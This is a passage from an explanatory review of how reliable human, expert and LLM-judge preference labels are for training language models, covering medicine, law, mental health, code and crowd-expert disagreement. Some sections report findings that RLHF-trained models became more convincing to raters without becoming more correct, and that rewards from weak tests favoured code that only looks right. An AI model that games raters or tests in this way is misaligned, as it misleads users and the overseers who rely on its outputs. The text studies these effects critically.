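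The three minutes that Wen and colleagues allowed is too short to read a typical passage, which has about 4,000 words and takes most people around a quarter of an hour. Pang and colleagues estimate that their untimed readers spent 50–60 minutes on a passage and its 20 questions. That is also about three minutes per question, but these readers had to read the passage only once. Raters who are shown a new document with every pair have to do the full reading each time. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from how the work is organised, and giving one rater many questions about the same document would be an easy remedy.

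Help with checking can also substitute for reading. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave people hard QuALITY questions with two possible answers but no access to the story. Without help, they were right 60% of the time, about as often as the raters in the later study were with three minutes and the full text, although the questions differed. With one AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, accuracy rose to 78%. With two advisers arguing for opposite answers, it reached 88%, close to the 89% earlier readers achieved with the text.

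The advisers could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text exactly, so a judge could rely on a passage without searching for it. The whole exchange ran to at most 900 words. Having an opponent also mattered. In tests with a language model as judge, making a lone adviser more persuasive lowered the judge's accuracy, while making both debaters more persuasive raised it. But Wen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which two-turn debates did not help people with hard reading questions.

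The obvious way to help people judge programs is to let them run the code. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) cite studies showing that people often misjudge whether code is correct when they can't run it. They built a public voting site that runs both models' programs before anyone votes. Most language models used as judges agreed more closely with human votes when they saw the results of running the code. The study did not compare people's votes with and without those results.

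The ten students could already run the programs, but they still misjudged 31% of them before RLHF and 46% afterwards. Running a program is a quick check, but it only shows what the program does on the inputs the rater chooses, and the rater still has to work out which inputs are needed. A rater who tries two or three simple inputs has checked much less than the 34 tests in the key, and writing the other thirty would take far longer than ten minutes.

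### People and models as annotators

If people lack the time or skill to check, a developer might have language models label the pairs instead. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a family of open reward models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used both people and language models to sort through 40 million preference pairs. They concluded that language models were more efficient and more reliable than human annotators on mathematics and coding, partly because few annotators are experts in every kind of problem. They based this conclusion on their experience and give no separate figures for those two subjects.

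They report how often several methods reproduced the labels in their human-verified set. "Objective" pairs include factual questions, mathematics and code.

| Source of the label | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

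Language models working alone did worse than unaided people, even on objective pairs, and combining the two worked better than either. This doesn't quite contradict the remark about mathematics and coding, because the models' errors may have been mostly on the factual questions. The comparison also favours mixed methods, because people produced the reference labels with the help of search engines and language models. A method that resembles that process should agree with the labels more often, whether or not it is more accurate.

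Results on JudgeBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known correct choice, suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the model. Liu and colleagues list GPT-4o at 75% on mathematics and 59.5% on coding. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 87.5% on mathematics and 100% on coding at its highest setting, but only 67.5% on knowledge questions. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

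The same team tested whether tools improve human labels. Training on labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised a reward model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. Labels from people who also had written guidance for each pair raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure, which included search engines and language models, raised it to 74.2. This is only indirect evidence that the labels improved, because the benchmarks measure the reward model and not the labels. Annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, so the improvement did not require long reading.

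### Replacing the label with a check

In mathematics and programming, developers can also replace the judge with an automatic check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program compares the model's final answer with a known key, or runs its code against tests, and gives a reward only if the attempt passes. Liu and colleagues cite several 2025 projects that use such checks, including DeepScaleR for mathematics and DeepCoder for programming.

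Wen and colleagues ran a small version of this as a control. When they rewarded the reading model only for correct choices and the programming model only for passing every test, correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than under the original rewards.

Their main programming experiment gives reason for caution about such checks, because its reward was also automatic. Only the number of tests varied. Rewarding programs for passing two easy tests produced programs that people approved more often but that were correct no more often, whereas rewarding them for passing the full set improved the programs. An automatic check removes the effects of a rater's haste and personal preferences, but it is only as good as its tests, which someone still has to write.

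Code that passes every test can also be hard to read. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyses the 4,731 votes from the BigCodeArena site and notes that preferences there also depend on readability, maintainability, efficiency and interface quality, which running a program does not fully capture. For 41% of the pairs it examined, the preference was so slight that detecting it reliably would take more than 300 votes. Rater error may explain some of these slight preferences, but two working programs can also be about equally good.

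Another gap is that the reward in the reading control depended only on the choice of answer, so nothing in training improved the explanations. Raters often found them unconvincing and marked themselves unsure, even though the model was now right more often. A developer who wants answers that people can follow as well as trust still needs someone to judge the explanations, preferably after checking which answer is correct.

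## Medicine, mental health and law

Few answers in medicine or law can be checked the way unit tests check a program. A patient may not know for months whether advice was sound, and a client may never know. Researchers in these fields therefore tend to treat professionals' judgments as the standard and measure how far other raters depart from it. This works well when any competent professional would give much the same answer. When competent professionals disagree, a label can match one expert's judgment and contradict another's, and researchers have no answer key to check which is right.

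### Lay trust in medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. The researchers classed an answer as high accuracy if no physician said no and at most two said maybe, and as low accuracy if most verdicts were maybe or worse. By this standard, 56% of the AI answers were high accuracy and 44% were low accuracy.

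In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. The answers came from a pool of 30 by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5, except in the first row.

| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share called valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
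| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfying | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' answers for validity, trust and completeness. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about the same as the doctors' answers, with slightly higher averages that could be due to chance. Participants found both groups of AI answers easier to understand, which may explain part of their advantage.

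The two groups of AI answers are the better guide to label accuracy, because one model wrote them all in much the same style. Their trust ratings differ by only 0.20 points. Using the same rough conversion as for the chatbot screenshot experiment on everyday facts, a high-accuracy answer would get the higher rating about 56% of the time, compared with 55% for correct answers in that experiment. Nobody in either experiment saw a good and a bad answer side by side.

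The physicians' verdicts are also less reliable than the labels "high accuracy" and "low accuracy" suggest. The four physicians knew they were grading AI answers. Three of them later graded the doctors' answers, again knowing the source, and the AI answers scored much lower on accuracy. Six other physicians graded both sets without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy. Some answers may therefore have been labeled low-accuracy partly because the graders distrusted AI, and others because three physicians were merely unsure. The public's failure to prefer the doctors' answers may not have been a mistake.

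*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a forum where people ask doctors medical questions. Five physicians rated the accuracy of each answer, and ten lay people rated how trustworthy it seemed. Everyone rated all 90 answers without knowing which model wrote them. The table gives the average ratings and the correlation between the two groups' ratings across each model's 30 answers. The last column is an approximate 95% confidence interval, calculated from the sample size.

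| Model | Physicians' accuracy rating | Lay trust | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 3.98 | 0.03 | −0.33 to 0.39 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.12 | −0.25 to 0.46 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 3.49 | 3.83 | 0.47 | 0.14 to 0.71 |

Thirty answers per model are too few to show that lay people were better at judging Gemini's answers than ChatGPT's, because the intervals overlap widely. Noise in the ratings also lowers the correlations. The reliability of each panel's average rating was about 0.5, where 1 is perfect, so the correlation could hardly exceed 0.5 even if both groups were responding to exactly the same quality. The correlation for Gemini is therefore about as high as this design could produce. The other two correlations look low even after allowing for noise, but a moderate relationship remains possible.

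Lay trust correlated more strongly with the physicians' ratings of logical consistency (0.50 for ChatGPT, 0.45 for Gemini and 0.11 for Claude). People without medical training can often tell whether an explanation is logically consistent, but they may not know whether its premises are true. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate tended to be harder for lay people to understand (−0.37), so a rater who preferred the clearer answer would tend to pick the less accurate one.

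Physicians and lay people ranked the three models in the same order, although the gap between best and worst was 0.54 points for physicians and 0.15 for lay people. Lay ratings might therefore be good enough to compare models but not to judge individual answers, which is what a reward model needs to learn to do. But with only three models, the two groups would agree on the order one time in six by chance.

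### Where doctors disagree with one another

Doctors disagree about difficult cases even when they aren't grading AI answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites earlier research in which pathologists reached the standard diagnosis for 75% of breast biopsies overall, but for only 48% of those with borderline abnormalities. The paper examines the sources of such disagreement in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. The data contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an AI answer met a written criterion, such as sending the user to emergency care when necessary.

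In most cases two physicians gave a verdict, and they disagreed in 22.5% of all cases. Physicians passed 77% of answers overall. If they had passed answers at random at that rate, two physicians would have disagreed about 35% of the time, so they agreed clearly more often than chance would predict, but their verdicts were far from uniform.

Most of the variation in physicians' verdicts depended on the particular case or on chance. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of it, so dismissing unusually harsh or lenient physicians would do little to reduce disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Medical specialty made little difference either. Borgohain and Mariathas compared 300 pairs of specialties and found none whose disagreement rates differed significantly.

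Disagreement did depend on whether a prompt left out important information or was ambiguously worded. Other physicians had already marked the prompts with these problems, as well as those that raised a question medicine has not settled. Missing information or unclear wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, which would raise a disagreement rate of 20%, for example, to about 39%. Medical uncertainty left the odds almost unchanged, at 1.01 times those for prompts with no uncertainty.

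Perhaps physicians can agree on how to label answers to an unsettled medical question because they agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. They can disagree even when the medical answer is well established if the prompt omits details such as the patient's age or medication, because each physician has to guess them and different guesses lead to different verdicts. However, missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so fuller prompts would remove only a small part of it.

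Physicians can also disagree because an answer is incomplete. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, compared the grades that two independent groups of physicians gave the same answers. The groups agreed substantially overall, but their larger disagreements often involved plausible answers that did not spell out when to seek emergency care, which medicines to avoid or how to follow up. One physician may give credit for advice that the answer only implies, while another may fail the answer for not stating it. More explicit grading instructions would probably help, because the physicians may agree about the medicine.

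### Mental health and diet

Psychiatrists sometimes disagree about what good care looks like, which is harder to fix with clearer instructions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about problems such as psychosis, suicidal thoughts and ADHD. After a 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy, likelihood of harm and "boundaries" (how clearly the reply conveyed the limits of an AI).

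The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between replies. Values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor. Agreement ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, with correctness at 0.204. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to 0.22–0.56. Disagreement was greatest on replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where ratings deviated by about 0.60 points on average, and smallest on replies about ADHD, at 0.46.

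In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. Expert C looked for attention to the user's culture. For boundaries, Expert C gave high marks only if the reply reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while Expert A was satisfied if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that each psychiatrist applied a coherent clinical framework, and that averaging their ratings produces a compromise none of them would endorse.

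The numbers make the problem for preference labels look worse than it is, though, because they count differences in strictness as disagreement. Expert C gave 92% of replies a 2 for boundaries, while Expert A mostly gave 3, 4 or 5. Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was −0.203 for this factor. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as some raters scoring high when others scored low. But if one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither ranked any reply above another. Jafari and colleagues also note that when Expert A gave a 4, Expert C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. Since Expert C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, Expert C's rating barely depended on Expert A's.

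A uniformly strict psychiatrist may choose the same reply from a pair as a lenient colleague, but some of the disagreement would probably remain in pairwise labels. For example, Experts B and C might well choose differently between a warm reply without a disclaimer and a colder one with a clear disclaimer. The study did not collect pairwise choices, so it can't show how often this would happen.

Other limitations make it hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from clinical philosophy. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so it is unknown how much their ratings would have changed on another day. The paper also describes the harm scale in opposite ways in different places, so it is unclear whether Expert C rated the replies most harmful or least harmful. A sample of three psychiatrists trained in the United States is enough to show that such differences exist, but not how common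 they are.

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues had ten clinical psychologists and ten dietitians each choose between answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo to 25 prompts in their own field. The psychologists agreed with one another 72% of the time and the dietitians 75%, where random choice would give 50%. GPT-4o was considerably stronger than GPT-3.5-turbo, which may have made these choices easier than choices between two answers from the same model.

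The researchers then had GPT-4 judge the same pairs. When told to act as an expert, it agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%. Without that instruction, the figures were 64% and 60%. These percentages are all multiples of four, which would fit a sample of 25 prompts per field. If so, the instruction raised agreement by only one prompt in each field, which is too little to show that it helps.

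Lay people agreed with the LLM judge more often than the experts did. Ten lay people for each field compared the same pairs and agreed with the judge 80% of the time when it wasn't told to act as an expert. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that developers train such models mostly on lay preferences, so the models learn to choose as lay people do. The study can't test that explanation, but it suggests that a developer who replaces experts with an LLM judge may get labels closer to those of lay people than to those of experts.

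The written explanations indicate some of what the judge missed. One psychologist objected to an answer that, based on a few vague symptoms, told someone which disorder they probably had, and a dietitian objected to a misleading claim about carbohydrates. The judge often overlooked such errors and tended to equate clarity with detail, while the experts worried that too much detail would overwhelm a client. When asked which answer was more accurate, the judge agreed with psychologists 80% of the time but with dietitians only 56%. Each percentage is based on about ten questions, however, and newer judges may do better.

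### Legal advice and legal documents

Lay people also seem to like AI answers to legal questions. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) gave people in the United Kingdom 18 short problems about traffic, planning or property law, half with advice from a lawyer and half with advice from GPT-4o. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

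| Participants | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 78 new people, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| 50 people, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |

When people didn't know the source, they were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice than on lawyers' advice, though the gap was smaller in the second experiment. When they knew the source, the difference was not significant. In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell the two kinds of advice apart and did only slightly better than chance. Given one text of each kind, they would have rated the lawyer's text as more likely to come from a lawyer about 59% of the time.

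None of this shows that people preferred worse advice, because Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether any of it was correct. In one of their examples, a user said their father had received a ticket under a section of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated that name and described the offence as obstructing the road. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, under which the offence would be breaking a traffic order for that road. A lay reader could feel equally confident acting on either explanation, even though they describe different offences.

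Good advice can also make people less willing to act. In another example, a tenant says the landlord agreed to a dog but later pointed to a "no pets" clause in the contract. The lawyer explains that the tenant could argue that the conversation changed the lease, but warns that this would be hard. That warning should lower the tenant's confidence, so a model trained on willingness to act might learn to leave such warnings out, much as preferences for an assertive tone can discourage hedging on everyday facts.

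People's willingness to follow advice also depends on what it tells them to do. In all three examples in the paper, the model suggested consulting a professional or a charity, whereas the lawyers did so in only one. Someone can be willing to call a solicitor without trusting the legal analysis that came with the suggestion. Ease of reading probably doesn't explain the preference, because the model's advice scored as harder to read on a standard measure, although it was shorter (an average of 124 words compared with 170).

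Lawyers can look past a confident tone and judge the substance, but the form of the question may affect how accurately their answers reflect their judgment. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares two ways of asking lawyers to judge documents. It uses 30 tasks typical of large American law firms, such as analysing a court order or revising a clause in a client's favour. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three documents, aiming for intermediate quality in one, good in another and excellent in the third. Practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience then either scored the three documents against a detailed rubric or chose the better document in each pair.

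The researchers combined the lawyers' judgments for each task into a ranking of the three levels and compared it with the intended order using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal. The average was 0.908 for pairwise choices and 0.150 for rubrics. With three documents, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so 0.908 is roughly equivalent to perfect rankings on 24 or 25 of the 30 tasks and one such swap on each of the rest. Pairwise choices were also faster, at a median of 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7 for rubrics.

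The result is encouraging for preference labels, but a high correlation for the combined ranking doesn't mean individual labels were equally good. About 17 lawyers contributed pairwise choices on each task. If each lawyer picked the intended document only 65% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of 17 would still pick it about 90% of the time. A developer who collects one label per pair would get labels that are correct only 65% of the time.

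The quality levels are also only a proxy for truth, since a document written to be "intermediate" might state the law just as correctly as an "excellent" one. The prompts asked the model to raise or lower depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance together. The paper acknowledges that the prompts may have left stylistic signs of the intended level, which lawyers could pick up without assessing the substance. Rubrics award points for specific content and subtract them for invented facts, so they might do better on documents that are strong in some respects and weak in others, such as a polished brief that relies on the wrong precedent, which raters need to catch in real legal work.

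### What hiring experts can change

Experts help most with settled questions, where the profession knows the answer and lay people don't. Suppose crowdworkers pick the more accurate of two answers about a drug interaction 55% of the time, and pharmacists pick it 90% of the time. In the simple Bradley-Terry case, replacing the crowdworkers with pharmacists raises the reward gap in favour of the accurate answer from 0.20 to 2.20. Expert labels can be expensive. *JudgmentBench* values its lawyers' time at about $242,000 for roughly 3,000 judgments. But on a settled question, one good expert can replace many lay raters, and a second can catch the first one's mistakes.

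When competent experts disagree on a question, the label depends on which experts the developer hires. Suppose 60% of psychiatrists would choose a cautious reply and 40% a warmer one. In a randomly chosen panel of three, the majority would favour the warmer reply 35% of the time. Two developers who each hired such a panel would get opposite labels about 46% of the time, even if every psychiatrist was careful and well trained. A larger panel would favour the cautious reply more consistently, but this would only show which reply more psychiatrists prefer.

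Expert labels are still useful in these cases, because experts who disagree about the best answer can rule out many bad ones. A psychiatrist who puts safety first and one who puts engagement first would presumably both reject a reply that encouraged a delusion, and either could spot a false claim about a medicine. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical framework before they start labelling, so that developers can see which approach each label represents. A crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers. This is harder for developers of a general assistant, because they don't know whether the next user will be in danger or just curious.

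Sometimes a developer can turn a dispute over standards into a question of fact. Expert A and Expert C disagreed about whether a reply has to say that it comes from an AI. If the developer decides that it must, almost any rater can check whether it does. Someone still has to make and defend that decision, and collecting labels from more psychiatrists would not settle it. Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion among experts would resolve such disputes, since one of them would have to give up a defensible view. They did not have the psychiatrists discuss their ratings afterwards, so some of the disagreement might be easier to resolve than they expect.

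In other cases there is a correct answer, but experts don't know it either. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found clinicians' predictions of suicide only marginally better than chance. Whether a reply makes a suicidal person safer depends on what that person does over the following weeks or months, which no rater can see. One of the psychiatrists said, "There's no blood test for a good response." A larger panel would mostly give a more precise estimate of what psychiatrists believe. Finding out whether they are right would require following up the people who received the replies.

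## Crowdworkers and experts judging the same answers

The comparisons between lay people and experts in medicine and law covered a few dozen questions each. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined MultiPref, a much larger dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point preference scale. Jha's analysis uses three labels: A is better, B is better, or they are tied.

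The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs, including milder disagreements where one chose a winner and the other called a tie. Jha gives no matching figure for crowdworkers, but both pools were unanimous on only 27.6% of pairs. Crowdworkers therefore agreed with each other on about 55% of the pairs that the experts agreed on, and presumably on a smaller share of the rest. So the experts don't seem to have been much more or less consistent than the crowd.

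### Ties and split votes

When two experts disagree, there is no majority label to compare with the crowd's. Jha's main analysis therefore uses only the 2,885 pairs on which each pool was unanimous. The pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4%, one pool called a tie and the other chose a winner.

To include the remaining pairs, a researcher needs a rule for split votes. The table shows how much the choice of rule matters.

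| Treatment of split votes | Labels differ | Winner reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Count them as ties | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| Choose B over a tie, and a tie over A | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| Choose A over a tie, and a tie over B | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| Choose A over B, and B over a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |

The 2.5% and 9.2% figures are based on the same reversals. If split votes count as ties, two pools can pick opposite winners only when both are unanimous. This happens in about 265 pairs, which is 9.2% of 2,885 and 2.5% of 10,461.

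The 29.8% figure includes many reversals that the rule itself creates. Suppose one expert chooses A, the other chooses B, and both crowdworkers choose B. Three of the four people prefer B, but the rule turns the experts' split vote into a vote for A and counts the pair as a reversal. This happens often because B won 1.78 times as often as A in MultiPref.

Even the 9.2% figure doesn't show that experts and crowdworkers have different standards, because two identical pools would also sometimes pick opposite winners. If there were no ties and each of the four raters independently picked the same answer 80% of the time, both pairs would be unanimous on 46% of items and would pick opposite winners on 11% of those. A better test would use all the items where the four raters split two against two. If the pools were interchangeable, the two experts would be on the same side in a third of these splits,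 so a much higher share would point to a real difference. Jha does not report this test.

The paper's second dataset also suggests that expertise may not explain much of the disagreement. It contains judgments from MT-Bench, an older benchmark, by the benchmark's authors and by recruited experts. On 246 comparisons without split votes, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and named opposite winners on 8.5%. Neither group was made up of lay people, but they named opposite winners about as often as the experts and crowdworkers did in MultiPref.

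If close calls caused most of the disagreement, crowdworkers and experts should disagree less often when a strong model is compared with a weak one. Jha divided the MultiPref comparisons into three groups by the difference in quality between the models. Crowdworkers' and experts' labels differed on 48.1% of pairs in the group with the smallest difference, 50.3% in the middle group and 51.4% in the group with the largest. But these figures are far above 23.6%, so they evidently include split votes, and the tie-breaking rule may hide a real trend. Model quality is also only a rough guide to the quality of a particular answer, because a strong model can make an obvious mistake and a weak one can answer an easy question as well as a strong one.

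### Stable rankings and changing labels

Jha also ranked the six models by win rate, once with the experts' labels and once with the crowd's. The two rankings were identical, even under the rule that produced reversals on 29.8% of pairs. MT-Bench gave the same result with a different set of six models.

The rankings can stay the same because each MultiPref model appears in about 3,500 comparisons. When the crowd reverses the experts' verdict on one pair, the model that gains may lose from a reversal on another pair. Most of these changes cancelled out, so switching from expert to crowd labels moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. That was too little to change the order of these six models, but it could change the order of models with closer win rates.

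According to Jha, switching pools changes the gap between two models by an amount with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If these changes are normally distributed, two models that are 4 points apart would swap places about 6% of the time. The table shows the effect of having more models in the same range of win rates. Its third column uses the 2.6-point standard deviation, and its last column gives Jha's estimates.

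| Models ranked | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair of neighbours swaps | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 99.97% |

These estimates assume that the models are evenly spaced, which the real six were not. Two of them were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha gives that pair alone a 38% chance of swapping. Applying the same method to all the actual gaps gives roughly a 60% chance that at least one model would move. Jha also resampled the comparisons, found a change in 28% of the samples, and treats this as support for the method. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because resampling starts from the shifts that actually occurred, while the formula gives probabilities for new ones. The exact probabilities are therefore doubtful, but long rankings will clearly be less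 stable than short ones, although a change may only mean that two neighbours trade places.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) also found that an LLM judge agreed with experts more on systems than on single answers. It compared the judge's scores with experts' preferences among research reports from six AI systems. The correlation was 0.40 for the ranking of systems and 0.25 for individual reports. Experts agreed with one another on only 55% of pairs, similar to the rate in MultiPref.

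Crowd and expert labels can rank models the same way and still train different reward models. Suppose the crowd prefers model X's answers about tax while experts prefer model Y's, and the opposite is true for cooking. X and Y could have the same overall win rates under both sets of labels. But a reward model trained on the crowd's labels would learn to favor whatever distinguishes X's tax answers, while one trained on the experts' labels would favor whatever distinguishes Y's. The crowd's mistakes about tax and cooking cancel in the ranking because it averages over prompts, but they don't cancel when the reward model scores a new answer about tax.

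A reward model can average out some labeling mistakes if they fall at random among similar prompts. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, tested this by randomly swapping labels in three training datasets and measuring how often the resulting reward models picked the preferred answer in RewardBench, a separate benchmark.

| Training data | No labels swapped | 20% swapped | 40% swapped |
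|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| HH-RLHF | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |

The same amount of noise did far more damage to the Skywork data than to the other two datasets, so a reversal rate alone doesn't predict how much noise will harm a reward model. Differences between rater pools may also be systematic, in which case collecting more labels would not average them out. Jha did not train any reward models and presents the effect on them as a conjecture.

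### What a reversal implies about accuracy

A reversal means that one pool chose the less accurate reply only if the question has a factual answer and one reply is closer to it. If this were true of all 2,885 unanimous pairs, the two pools' error rates would add up to at least 9.2%. The experts might be right every time and the crowd wrong on 9.2% of pairs, or the other way round. Both pools might also be wrong on many of the pairs where they agree, and comparing their labels would not reveal this.

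Jha's analysis of MultiPref has no verified answers, so it can't show whether the crowdworkers or the experts are more accurate. It also doesn't break the results down by subject. A reversal rate of 9.2% could mean that the two pools differ slightly on everything, or that they nearly always agree except on a few subjects where the crowd is badly misinformed. Only the second would point to a decoupled domain. Sorting the roughly 265 reversed pairs by subject and checking the factual ones would be a modest job, and would at least show which pool was right when they disagreed.

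### LLM judges and the crowd

Developers often test an LLM judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Jha had three openly available models judge a sample of 2,500 MultiPref pairs, showing each pair in both orders. The main comparison uses only pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. The last column of the table also includes the inconsistent pairs, as Jha had planned before running the experiment.

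| Judge | Agreed with experts | Agreed with crowd | Lean towards crowd (95% interval) | Lean on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points (3.4 to 10.3) | 2.6 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points (2.2 to 8.2) | 4.3 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points (0.8 to 6.7) | 2.2 points |

All three judges leaned towards the crowd, but across all pairs the lean was smaller and no longer statistically significant for two of them. The judges also reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when the answers swapped places. When only the required output format changed, one judge agreed with its own earlier verdicts 47.2% of the time. Both effects are much larger than the lean towards the crowd, so a developer should fix these problems before worrying about whether the judge resembles the crowd or the experts.

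The direction of this lean fits Szymanski and colleagues' earlier finding that an LLM judge agreed more with lay people than with psychologists or dietitians. Hwang and colleagues report a related pattern among experts, whose preferences matched their LLM judge's overall scores on 65.0% of pairs when the experts had chosen questions in or near their field, and on 57.3% when they had written questions about topics they knew intimately. With only 60 pairs in the first group and 75 in the second, this difference could easily be due to chance.

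Jha suggests that developers may have trained the judges on crowdworkers' preferences, but could not test this without knowing their training data. Jha considers the best clue to the cause to be that the more consistent judges leaned less towards the crowd. That pattern disappears when all pairs are included, because the judge with middling consistency then leans most towards the crowd.

LLM judges tend to make correlated errors, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent tests. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared one model's choices between two replies to hate speech with the choices of 11 other models and of experts. When both replies answered the same hateful post, the model's average agreement was 0.390 with the other models and 0.107 with the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance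 and 1 is perfect agreement.

### When raters use AI

Comparing people with LLM judges makes sense only if the people make their own judgments. In September, Cox (2026) reported in the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which hires some of these contractors, told Cox that it forbids the practice and removes anyone it catches.

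These accounts don't establish how common AI use is, or whether AI chose the ratings. An earlier article, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), described contractors who read a ChatGPT user's prompt, summarised the request, and rated and critiqued several answers. A contractor could use AI to write the critique and still choose the ratings personally. Human ratings can also be unreliable when no AI is involved. One person who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

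AI use is hard to detect even when raters write full sentences. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written responses from crowdworkers, and 44 had noticed responses written by AI. Their most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work. A preference label has no writing style to check, and a rater who copies a chatbot's choice can wait before submitting it.

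*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows that a model's suggestions can strongly affect raters. In its experiment, 410 crowdworkers marked the themes in excerpts from community conversations, with five people per excerpt. In the main dataset, a majority of unaided raters chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. This rose to 81–87% when raters could see GPT-4's suggestions. Using the assisted labels as the answer key also raised GPT-4's measured performance from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its labels had not changed. Copying may be less common in ordinary preference work, because marking themes is different from comparing answers and the researchers showed the suggestions to every assisted rater.

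If many raters consult similar models, hiring more raters adds fewer independent opinions. Suppose unaided raters choose the more accurate answer 60% of the time, and 30% of them start copying a chatbot. Label accuracy rises to 72% on questions the chatbot gets right and falls to 42% on questions it gets wrong. On the questions it gets wrong, a majority vote of 25 raters would be right about 21% of the time, compared with 85% without the copying. AI help could therefore improve the labels overall while making them worse on the questions where the model most needs correction.

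Copying from language models could also make an LLM judge look more reliable, because the judge would partly be agreeing with other models. If crowdworkers used AI more than experts did, copying might even be part of why the judges lean towards the crowd in MultiPref. Jha's study offers no evidence on whether either group used AI.

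## Disputed and unfamiliar science

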